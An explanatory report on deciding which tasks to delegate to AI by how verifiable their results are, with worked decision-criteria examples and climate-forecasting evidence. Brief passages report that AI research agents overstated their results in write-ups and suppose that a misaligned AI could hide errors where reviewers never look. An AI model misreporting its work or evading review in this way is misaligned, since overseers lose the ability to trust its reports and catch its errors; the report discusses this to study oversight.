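
The worker chooses d and s to maximise bP − ℓ(1 − P) − C. The employer's objective is similar but gives more weight to the result and less to the worker's effort.

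In the example Huang and colleagues use for their charts, success gains the worker 8 and failure costs 6. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The AI costs nothing to run, checking costs s, and the chance of spotting an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. Four slightly different workers would then make these choices:

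| Checking skill α | Cost by hand | Worker's choice | Chance of success | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.0 | By hand | 75% | 7.20 |
| 0.36 | 1.0 | AI, checked | 74.3% | 7.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | By hand | 75% | 7.11 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | AI, unchecked | 65% | 4.90 |

Working by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 1, leaving 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1, or 3.5. With a checking skill of 0.36, the best effort is 0.76, which catches 35% of the AI's errors. Checking and redoing the work then reduce the payoff by 0.88 on average, leaving 3.516, so the worker uses the AI. With a skill of 0.34, the best payoff from checked AI work is 3.473, so the worker does the task by hand. The worker switches between the two at a skill of about 0.353.

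The switch is abrupt because, for any given checking effort, the worker's payoff is a straight line in d. The worker should always use the AI if the line slopes up and never use it if the line slopes down. A tiny change in skill can reverse the slope. Workers who are poor at checking can jump straight from manual work to unchecked AI. Leaving everything to the AI lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which lowers the worker's payoff by 14 × 0.1, or 1.4. Once the effort of manual work reduces the payoff by more than that, a worker who doesn't find checking worthwhile hands over the whole task.

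The shift from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual in this example. If manual work costs 1.5, checking begins at a skill of about 0.16, and at a skill of 0.2 the worker puts in only 31% of the maximum effort and catches 11% of errors. The other jumps also become smoother if partial delegation is easier than full delegation. When Huang and colleagues add a cost of 0.1d², the worker with a skill of 0.36 uses the AI for about 8% of the work instead of all of it.

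Improvements in a worker's checking skill or in the AI can leave the employer worse off. A worker who can do the task by hand at a cost of 1 and has a checking skill between about 0.35 and 0.39 checks well enough to prefer the AI, but not well enough for the employer to benefit. A better AI can hurt the employer more. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with the same cost and a checking skill of 0.15 switches from working by hand, which succeeds 75% of the time, to delegating without checking, which succeeds 70% of the time.

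An employer that can observe checking could pay for it. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would persuade the worker in the last row to check a little, raising the employer's payoff from 4.9 to about 5.3. That is still far below the 7.05 the employer would get if this worker did the task by hand. The model leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects correct work, so it probably overstates the value of checking.

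### The delay before errors show

Time is the main cost of verification in Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They compare the cost of automating a task i with the cost of verifying it:

c_A(i) = H_i / [K × (A + K_P)]

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S.

H_i measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, and A and K_P are public and private knowledge. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the delay before anyone can see whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience. Automation pays if c_A is below the wage. Verification is affordable if c_H is below B, the most anyone will pay for it. These two tests divide tasks into four zones:

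| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power lowers c_A but not c_H, so it moves tasks up the table but not left. This is the reason for the worry that AI will do more and more work that nobody has the resources to verify.

Suppose that the daily wage w is 1, experience S is 5 and the budget B is 20. The authority can afford to verify tasks whose errors appear within BS/w, or 100 days. Flood forecasts are well within this limit, but a capacity plan whose mistakes take ten years to appear exceeds it. Hiring more experienced experts raises the limit only if their wages rise more slowly than their experience. If experience doubles and the wage rises 2.8-fold, the limit falls from 100 days to about 71.

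Delegation can also reduce the experience that people need for checking. In the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on ordinary work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. Someone who spends half their time on such work and loses 10% of their experience a year ends up with an S of 5. If AI takes over most of that work and the share drops to a fifth of their time, S falls to 2 and the 100-day limit falls to 40 days. Catalini and colleagues recommend deliberate practice, such as simulations, to make up the difference.

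The formula makes the verification burden ten times larger for a ten-year delay than for a one-year delay, even if the review itself takes an afternoon. This is reasonable for an expert who guarantees the outcome and stays liable for it, but it exaggerates the burden of a simple second opinion. The formula also misclassifies grid switching as easy to verify, because a bad switching order shows its effects within seconds, even though that is too late to prevent the blackout.

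### A check on the capacity plan

Suppose the authority can buy a review of the AI's capacity plan for 3 million a year, and that the review turns every hidden error into a visible one. The plan's payoffs were 12, 2 and −10 million. With the review they become 9, −1 and −1 million, because a hidden error now costs the same as a visible one. The checked plan joins the table as a new option:

| | Payoffs | Largest regret if the law bars AI switching | Largest regret if the law allows it |
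|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | 4, 2, −1 | 8 | 16 |
| B: flood forecasts | 7, 3, −4 | 5 | 13 |
| C: capacity plan, unchecked | 12, 2, −10 | 10 | **10** |
| C: capacity plan, checked | 9, −1, −1 | **4** | 11 |
| D: grid switching | 20, −8, −40 | not available | 40 |
| Delegate nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 20 |

Under minimax regret, the authority should start with the checked plan if the law bars AI from switching the grid and with the unchecked plan if the law allows it, even though it would not hand switching to AI in either case.

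This is a worse result than the earlier cases of menu dependence, because whether the authority takes a precaution now depends on an option it has rejected. Grid switching would earn 20 million with reliable AI, so in that state the checked plan falls 11 million short and the unchecked plan only 8 million short. The unchecked plan's largest regret is the 10 million it would lose to hidden errors. Minimax regret therefore favors the unchecked plan, accepting that possible loss because the checked plan's largest regret is 1 million higher, measured against a task the authority considers too dangerous. Under this criterion, the authority would pay up to 4 million for the review if switching were off the menu, but only up to 2 million with switching on it. Minimax regret measures distance from the best option and does not value safety for its own sake, so a planner who wants the review cannot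 rely on it to recommend one.

Under the other criteria, the comparison between the two versions of the plan is the same whether or not switching is an option. Under expected value, the review is worth buying if the chance of hidden errors is above 25%. The engineer who puts that chance at 15% would skip the review, since the plan is worth 6.2 million without it and 5.0 million with it. The two engineers who put the chance at 30% and 50% would now rank the plan with the review first among all the options, by a small margin.

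The case for the review is clearer on robustness. The checked plan meets a loss limit of 2 million, which previously only permit summaries and delegating nothing could meet. In the simplified info-gap case with a required average gain of 3 million, the checked plan tolerates a 60% chance of hidden errors, compared with 41% for the unchecked plan. But if the authority requires 8 million, the review lowers the tolerance from 18% to 10%, because its cost uses up most of the margin.

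All of this assumes that the review finds every hidden error. If it catches only a share q of them, the average payoff in the hidden-errors state is −13 + 12q million. If switching is barred, flood forecasts replace the checked plan as the top-ranked option once q falls below two-thirds. If q is below a quarter, the authority would do better in the hidden-errors state without a review.

### Questions with short proofs and questions without

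Whether a review can find two-thirds of the errors depends partly on what the reviewer has to establish. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, defines NP as the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

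Suppose the authority asks whether any selection from 40 possible projects would supply every district for less than $500 million. There are about 1.1 trillion selections, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem of this kind. But if an AI proposes a selection, an engineer can check it in an afternoon by adding up the costs and the supply, without knowing how the AI found it.

This is rarely the question a planner most wants answered. If the authority asks whether a selection is the cheapest one that works, finding a single cheaper one that also works proves that it is not. Proving that it is the cheapest requires ruling out all the others, and there is no known short proof that does this in general. Proving that a plan is safe is hard for the same reason. A network of 30 lines, each either working or broken, has about 1.1 billion possible combinations. The plan is unsafe if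 any one of them causes a blackout, so finding a thousand harmless ones does not prove it safe. Determining whether any plan is safe in every combination is harder still, because even someone who has such a plan may have no quick way to prove that it is safe.

If costs and limits are all linear and the planner can choose any amount of each type of capacity, the calculation that finds the cheapest plan also produces a set of prices that proves no cheaper plan exists. This proof usually fails when projects are yes-or-no choices, but the same method can still give a lower bound on the cost. If that bound is $490 million, a plan costing $500 million is within about 2% of the best, and a planner who only wants a good enough plan can stop there. Narrowing the question also makes safety easier to check. In a network of 30 lines, testing every failure of a single line takes 30 runs, and testing every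 pair takes another 435.

Checking an AI agent itself, rather than one plan it has written, faces a different limit. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever open circuit 7. Someone could then write a program that runs any other program in a sealed simulation and opens circuit 7 if, and only if, the simulated program finishes. Applying the procedure to this new program would show whether the simulated one ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine that.

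Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for checking the behavior of all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written with proof in mind. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of states, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but most useful systems have far too many states to go through.

### Long tasks and vague goals

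Most reviews fail for more ordinary reasons, such as small chances of missing an error adding up over many steps. Suppose an AI makes an error in 2% of the steps of a task and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of containing an error the reviewer misses. If errors and misses are independent across n steps, the chance of at least one missed error is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. This is about 2% for ten steps, 18% for a hundred and 63% for five hundred. To keep it below 5% over five hundred steps, the reviewer could miss only about one error in 200.

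The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a single misunderstanding of the demand figures causes every error in the plan, the chance of at least one missed error could be far lower, but the errors would then occur together. Interactions between parts raise the chance, because two steps that are each correct can be wrong in combination. A plan with 20 parts has 190 pairs to check, and one with 100 parts has 4,950.

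Vague goals make errors easier to miss. A reviewer who can check that a pipe is 30 centimetres wide may not be able to tell whether a plan is "resilient". If each step has a 2% chance of error and vagueness raises the share of errors missed from 10% to 50%, the chance that at least one error goes unnoticed over a hundred steps rises from 18% to 63%.

Adding a second AI to check the first costs little, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence, since two similar systems may have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% get past both, and a third checker with the same blind spot would barely lower that figure. The authority would gain more from a checker that works differently, such as a physical simulation or an engineer who has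 not read the AI's explanation.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

The most impressive evidence that checking can keep up with AI comes from software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, used to be extremely slow. Verifying an operating system kernel called seL4 took 20 person-years.

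Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, whereas a proof covers every input it is stated for. Engineers could not read all 180 million lines, and they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because it just has to try again.

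The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own built-in tests. The proofs do not establish that a library gives the right answer, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could pass. They also do not cover other entry points, or differences between the model and a real chip.

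Mathematics shows how much a checkable format can help with verification. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check. This version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is far longer than Wiles's proof but easier to trust, because people need to check only that the statement it proves is Fermat's Last Theorem.

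The authority could use the same approach for part of grid switching. It might require a proof that the control software never disconnects both of a hospital's power lines at once. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would still depend on an accurate map of the network and on someone having thought to include the hospital in the requirements.

### How well people and AI check other work

Open-ended work has no proof checker, and the results are less encouraging. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The agents overstated these results in their write-ups. Owen and Bye could tell because they had the human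 method to compare against, which a planner commissioning original work would not have.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had even better-placed checkers. Agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the people who had written those papers reviewed the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Recurring faults included poor judgement about what is publishable and failure to abandon dead ends. Code can run correctly despite these faults, so a review limited to the engineering would have passed both papers.

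Ordinary checkers may do much worse than these experts. Huang and colleagues apply their model to a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients from chest X-rays, with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, which got 14 right on its own. The model implies that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors, despite spending about 62% as long on checking as on a full diagnosis.

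That 9.3% rests on a single extra correct case, and one more would have doubled it, so it is weak evidence of a typical detection rate. It is still a useful warning for an authority whose review of the capacity plan has to catch two-thirds of hidden errors to be the best option, because it is easy to mistake catching a few errors for catching most of them.

The evidence on longer tasks is mostly indirect. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI when tasks were harder and less predictable, even though the AI was less accurate on those tasks. They also cite work in which checking weakened under time pressure and complexity. In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, Bara (2026) cites a practitioners' guide in which senior developers performed about 19% worse on complex tasks with AI because they had to check its work. That figure predates the current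 models, which make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to find.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that standard tests often include only work that is easy to grade. They gave models tasks from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Judging the results took more work than a standard test. A planner who looks up an AI's scores is therefore likely to find plenty of evidence about easily checked tasks and little about tasks that are harder to check.

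### Is checking generally easier than doing?

People who have thought hard about AI disagree about how easy it is to check solutions. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on an online forum, argues against the view that checking is generally easy, which it attributes to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. If that view is right, people can delegate almost anything, including AI safety research, and reject whatever turns out badly.

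Bara notes that a developer who could not write the best possible sorting program can still verify that a given program sorts correctly. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that people can safely use a result without understanding how the AI reached it, provided they can verify the result. They give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples.

In reply, the essay's author thinks that most household goods, on close inspection, would turn out to be worse than they could be in ways the buyer never noticed, and that manufacturers do not fix these flaws because buyers cannot see them. In another example, a product needs 100 workers to do their jobs correctly. Even after it fails, the person who built one connector cannot tell whether that connector caused the failure. Formal verification does not fully solve the problem, because stating exactly what a program should do can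 take as much work as writing it.

Several commenters think this sets the standard too high. Someone buying a refrigerator couldn't have built one alone, and needs only one that is worth more than its price, not the best possible one. These commenters would compare how hard it is to check work with how hard it is to do work of the same quality. They also expect a sensible delegator to choose tasks that are easy to check and design systems that can tolerate a few mistakes. Another commenter replies that doing the work can be easier than checking it, because people who write their own code stay within what they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever code is submitted.

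The essay's author argues that most real problems fall outside NP. For example, nobody can write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for a person's long-term values. A commenter objects that NP classifies precise mathematical questions, and that choosing a refrigerator is not one. The commenter is right about the mathematics, but the lack of a precise question makes the practical problem harder, because a planner who cannot say exactly what would make a plan good has nothing to check it against, however fast the computer.

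Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is about a specific task. Christiano's side is right about the 40 projects and the sorting program, where anyone can run the test. The essay is more convincing about whether a capacity plan will serve the region well in 2050. The hardest cases are those with a misaligned AI. In the earlier calculation, the reviewer missed 10% of errors, as if they fell at random, but an AI that knows the reviewer's habits could put its errors where the reviewer never looks. Limiting the AI's inputs might make this harder. The authority could learn very little about its chances of catching deliberate errors from its record of catching honest mistakes.

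### Delegation tables based on verifiability

Some frameworks turn these considerations into a lookup table. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists verifiability among the traits that should decide how much freedom an AI gets, along with reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects) and subjectivity (whether success is a matter of taste). Bara goes further and gives a rule. A team rates how well-defined a task is, how easy its output is to verify, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The ratings determine one of four tiers:

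- **Tier 1:** a person does the work with AI help.
- **Tier 2:** the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it.
- **Tier 3:** a person reviews a sample, starting at 20% if there are no past data.
- **Tier 4:** the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

For some combinations, the rule bars AI completely. With plausible ratings for the authority's four tasks, it gives:

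| | Well-defined | Verifiable | AI's record | Harm from error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permit summaries | High | High | Established | Low | Tier 3 |
| B: flood forecasts | High | Medium | Established | High | Tier 1 |
| C: capacity plan | Low | Low | Emerging | High | No AI |
| D: grid switching | High | Medium | Unproven | High | No AI |

This is a cautious and fairly sensible order, and an official could apply it without estimating any probabilities. Bara also extends an AI's freedom slowly. A task needs at least three good work cycles to move from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and eight more to reach Tier 4, but one critical error moves it down immediately. The thresholds are reasoned estimates that nobody has yet tested in the field.

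The rule doesn't account for the size of the benefit, so a task worth 4 million a year and one worth 400 million get the same tier if their ratings match. The authority can use it to decide how closely to supervise each task, but still needs one of the earlier criteria to decide which tasks are worth doing. The waiting periods also suit frequent work much better than rare work. With two-week cycles, permit summaries could go from Tier 1 to Tier 4 in 32 weeks. A capacity plan that the authority writes every five years would need 15 years to reach Tier 2, even if the authority rated its harm as medium and let it start in Tier 1.

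Read literally, the rule would prevent any AI from ever qualifying for grid switching. An AI can improve its record only by working at a lower tier, but the rule bars an AI with an unproven record from every tier when the task could cause serious harm. The authority would have to make an exception for the trial beside its control room, in which engineers still operate the switches.

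## Climate planning

Climate planning includes some of the easiest AI work to check and some of the hardest, because a weather forecast can be checked within days, while the height of a flood wall may go untested for a century. Researchers have applied minimax regret to greenhouse gas emissions since at least the 1990s, so planners can see what the rule recommends for a real problem.

### Regret and emissions cuts

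*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) examines how fast the world should cut emissions when experts disagree about both the climate and how much to value the future. It uses six climate models, in which each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 1.6°C to 2.4°C, and seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year. A discount rate determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 1%, a loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today, and at 7% it counts as less than a dollar.

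Six models and seven rates make 42 combinations. For each one, DeCanio and colleagues calculated the path of emissions cuts that minimises total cost,

∫ ½(αA² + βT²) e^(−δt) dt,

where A is the cut in emissions at time t, T is the warming, δ is the discount rate, and α and β set the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They then calculated each path's regret if a different combination were true, and did the same for a policy of no cuts at all.

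They repeated the exercise for nine pairs of α and β. Every time, minimax regret selected a path designed for a 2% discount rate and for one of the three models with the most warming. In seven of the nine cases, the selected path kept peak warming below 2°C above the 1900–1910 level, even if the most sensitive model was right.

Minimax regret favors the low discount rate because doing too little is a much bigger mistake at low rates than at high ones. In one worked example with a 5% rate, climate change costs 0.79% of the discounted value of future world output if nobody cuts emissions and 0.51% under the best policy. With a 1% rate, the figures are 42% and 3.5%. The regret from doing nothing is therefore about 0.3% of output at the 5% rate and 38.5% at the 1% rate.

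DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with different values might all accept this rule, since it limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standards. But the rule doesn't treat those people equally. Minimax regret ranks policies by their largest regret, and someone who counts future generations almost fully will tend to have the largest regrets because more of the future enters the sum. The choice of policy also depends on which discount rates are included. If the list had started at 3%, the 2% path could not have been chosen.

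Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, ran a much larger comparison. They combined five scenarios for population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of climate damage, for a total of 100 model structures. They calculated the best policy for each structure, then tested each policy in all 100.

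The minimax-regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises average welfare, with all structures weighted equally, does so nearly 30 years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, expected peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas the worst combination of policy and structure reaches 5°C. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and 15 times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

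Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the smallest mean regret. It too reaches zero emissions in 2050, and they conclude that the result is not very sensitive to the form of regret. This is puzzling because, with equal weights, the policy with the smallest mean regret is also the one with the highest average welfare, as the section on expected value shows. Aversion to regret therefore cannot explain why the mean-regret policy reaches zero nearly 30 years before the equal-weight policy. A likelier explanation is that the mean-regret policy was chosen from 100 candidates, while the equal-weight policy could follow any path. If so, the equal-weight policy should have a mean regret at least as low as the mean-regret policy's. Minimax regret is a different rule from equal weighting, but the same restriction may partly explain why its policy also reaches zero about 30 years earlier.

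In both studies, the planner chooses a fixed policy path at the start and learns nothing afterward, although a real government could speed up or slow down as evidence arrived.

### A hedge worth $0.28 million

A large percentage cut in regret can be worth very little money. Palaisti (2026), in *Modelling Robust Lending Decisions under Climate Scenario Ambiguity*, considers a bank that must divide new lending among 16 industries before it knows which of four official climate scenarios will occur. No industry may receive more than 12.5% of the lending. Minimax regret cuts the largest regret by 29.1% compared with weighting the scenarios equally, which is about $280,000 on $100 billion of lending.

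The saving is tiny because the four scenarios lead to almost the same allocation. Seven industries get the full 12.5% in every scenario. The last 12.5% goes to entertainment and recreation in two scenarios and to the car industry in the other two, so minimax regret splits it between them. The split also raises the average regret across the four scenarios by about $0.14 million. The saving disappears if the cap is raised to 25% per industry. A planner should therefore check how much money separates the options before spending months choosing a rule.

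### Four tasks that could go to AI

None of these three studies used the criteria to choose climate tasks for AI. The task order in this report comes from a new application of the criteria, and no published study has tested it.

The regional authority might consider four tasks. Forecasting covers the weather and river levels over the next few days. Emulation uses a fast model to imitate a slow climate model. Local projections describe the region's climate several decades ahead. Sizing a flood defence means deciding how high a wall has to be.

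| | What a check compares the AI with | When an error shows | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Measured weather and river levels | Hours to days | Low for the system, but nobody can reissue a missed warning |
| Emulation | New runs of the full climate model | When those runs finish | Low until someone acts on the results |
| Local projections | Past climate and other models | Decades | Depends on what people have built |
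| Sizing a flood defence | Flood records and other design methods | At the next extreme flood | Very high once the wall is up |

The evidence for AI is by far the strongest in forecasting. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, as of September 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than any other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. The Center has used the model since 2025. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) describes how conventional models first showed October's Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin. A single storm is weak evidence, but the model's leading scores over two seasons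 are strong evidence of its accuracy. Lowry (2026) warns in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that competing AI models vary, so the authority cannot rely on DeepMind's scores when it buys a different system.

River forecasts are good but less impressive. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 2,003 river basins, using data from 2021 to 2024. Its median score was 0.53, similar to the leading global systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

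There is less evidence on how well AI predicts large floods than small ones. Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026), in *RiverFormer*, compared several systems at 1,033 river gauges. Their own AI model scored best on floods that occur about every 1.5 or two years. A rival AI model scored best on five-year and ten-year floods, and a physics-based reconstruction scored best on 20-year floods. But the number of flood events in the test fell from 6,718 at the lowest level to 92 at the highest. The comparison was also uneven, because the reconstruction is not a forecast and the rival model used it as an input. These results therefore don't show which system would give the best warning of a 20-year flood.

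### Everyday scores and record weather

An AI system's excellent forecasts on thousands of ordinary days don't guarantee that it will be reliable on extraordinary ones. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that mostly beat a leading physics-based model on average. On record heat, cold and wind in 2020, however, the physics-based model did better at almost all forecast lengths, and the AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

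This is partly because of how those models learned. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The model predicts 39°C, which minimises the expected squared error but doesn't show the 50% chance of breaking the record.

Newer AI systems avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possibilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of these systems with the European physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI systems, the figures were 9% to 17% and 11% to 21%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based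 ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI systems still scored better on measures that count false alarms.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year and also found them better at heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. For heat far beyond the old records, Google's WeatherNext 2 ensemble scored 61% better than the physics-based one two days ahead. Results for such extreme cases call for caution, because the test contained only 28 of them, counting each place and time separately, and the AI's error on them was 18% larger. It scored better because it assigned less probability to extreme heat that never came.

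Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 2,971 wind records in 2022 with one reference dataset and 5,838 with another. Changing the reference could also reverse the ranking of models, so an authority that issues flood warnings should score AI against its own river gauges.

The authority also has to decide which mistakes matter. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined single forecasts and found that which model wins depends largely on the measure. The physics-based model tends to win if the score covers only days when a record was broken, but such a score would reward a model for predicting disaster every day because it ignores false alarms. AI models generally win on measures that count false alarms. They missed more extremes than the physics-based model but raised fewer false alarms. If a missed flood costs the authority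 50 times as much as a false alarm, a system that rarely raises false alarms may be the wrong one to buy.

The authority might correct this weakness by issuing warnings at a lower predicted level. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this idea. After a statistical adjustment to every model, AI forecasts were more informative about extremes than physics-based forecasts in most settings, including heavy rain.

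AI's good scores on everyday weather did not justify trusting its forecasts of record-breaking weather. That required direct tests on record events, and AI now does better in those tests for heat. There are still too few of the largest floods to tell whether AI does better on them.

None of these tests covers a changed climate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A forecast also starts from measurements of today's atmosphere, which already reflect any warming so far, while a projection for 2060 has to be made without measurements from 2059.

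### Emulators, projections and flood walls

Both emissions studies relied on emulators, though not AI ones. DeCanio and colleagues reduced each of their six climate models to a single number, the warming per tonne of carbon. Rennels and colleagues used two simple climate models, which made it practical to test 10,000 combinations of policy and structure with many random draws for each. An AI emulator could add detail planners need, such as regional rainfall.

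The authority can check an emulator by holding back some runs of the full model and testing whether the emulator reproduces them. Those runs should include hotter futures than any in its training data, where it is most likely to fail. Weather scores cannot replace this test. The test cannot detect the full model's own errors, because a perfect emulator would reproduce them too. Of DeCanio and colleagues' six models, the most sensitive projects 55% more warming per tonne of carbon than the least sensitive, so most of them must be wrong by a fair amount.

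The authority cannot check local projections against anything like the held-back run. It can test an AI on the past, but DeCanio and colleagues note that nobody has shown that a model that fits historical data well will also predict climate well. This is an identification problem, so more past weather data would not solve it.

Measurements can take decades to show which of two climate projections is more accurate. Suppose one projection has the region warming by 0.2°C a decade and another by 0.3°C, and that yearly temperatures scatter around the trend by about 0.5°C, independently from year to year. After 30 years of measurements, the standard error of the trend is still about 0.1°C a decade, as large as the difference between the projections. The difference takes about 50 years to reach two standard errors, and the authority will have finished building by then.

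Flood defences combine this delay with very high costs. Engineers often design for the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. *Hapi* (2026), which presents an AI model for rivers, uses flood levels estimated from a 44-year record. Its 100-year level therefore extrapolates to 2.3 times the length of the record, which is routine in engineering, and its 500-year level to 11 times. If the climate were stable, a 44-year record would have a 64% chance of containing no 100-year flood. An AI could fit a more elaborate curve to those 44 years, but it would still have no data for checking the highest flood levels on the curve.

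The authority also learns little from watching the finished wall. A wall that really holds back the 100-year flood has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years without water coming over the top, compared with 55% for a wall that only holds back the 50-year flood. Thirty dry years would therefore hardly help the authority tell which wall it has.

### What each criterion recommends

Expected value favours forecasting first. It brings gains every day, and the authority can estimate the error rate for ordinary weather. Wessel and colleagues note that AI systems can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Emulation probably comes second, because it saves computing time but helps only when someone has a planning question to answer. For projections and flood defences, the authority would have to make up the probability of a serious error, and the ranking would depend mostly on that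 number.

A loss floor reverses the order of the first two tasks. An emulator's mistake does almost no harm until someone acts on it, and the authority can rerun the full model before any large commitment. A forecasting system, by contrast, could miss a flood on its first day. Projections meet the floor as long as nothing irreversible depends on them, but sizing a flood defence does not.

Like the floor, minimax regret rules out replacing the present flood warnings outright, but it can allow adding AI forecasts to them. Suppose AI forecasts are worth 7 million a year for their better warnings of small floods, but they miss the 20-year flood, which the present system would catch. Missing it costs 60 million. The authority could also run both systems and act on a warning from either, for an extra 1 million a year in upkeep and false alarms.

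| Invented example, in millions | Ordinary year | Year with a 20-year flood | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| AI alone | 7 | −53 | 4 | 59 |
| Both systems | 6 | 6 | **6** | **1** |

All three criteria favour running both the AI and the present system. Without that option, expected value would favour the AI alone, while minimax regret and a loss floor of 5 million would favour keeping the present system.

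The criteria disagree again if running both systems becomes expensive. Expected value supports dropping the old system once the extra cost exceeds 3 million a year, which is the 60 million loss multiplied by the 1-in-20 chance of the flood. Minimax regret and the loss floor support keeping both until the extra cost reaches 7 million. The expected-value threshold depends on the share of large floods that the AI misses and the old system catches. This share is 100% in the example. If it were 10%, the threshold would fall to 0.3 million. The results from Ozer and colleagues, with 92 events across 1,033 gauges, are far too sparse to estimate this share for one region.

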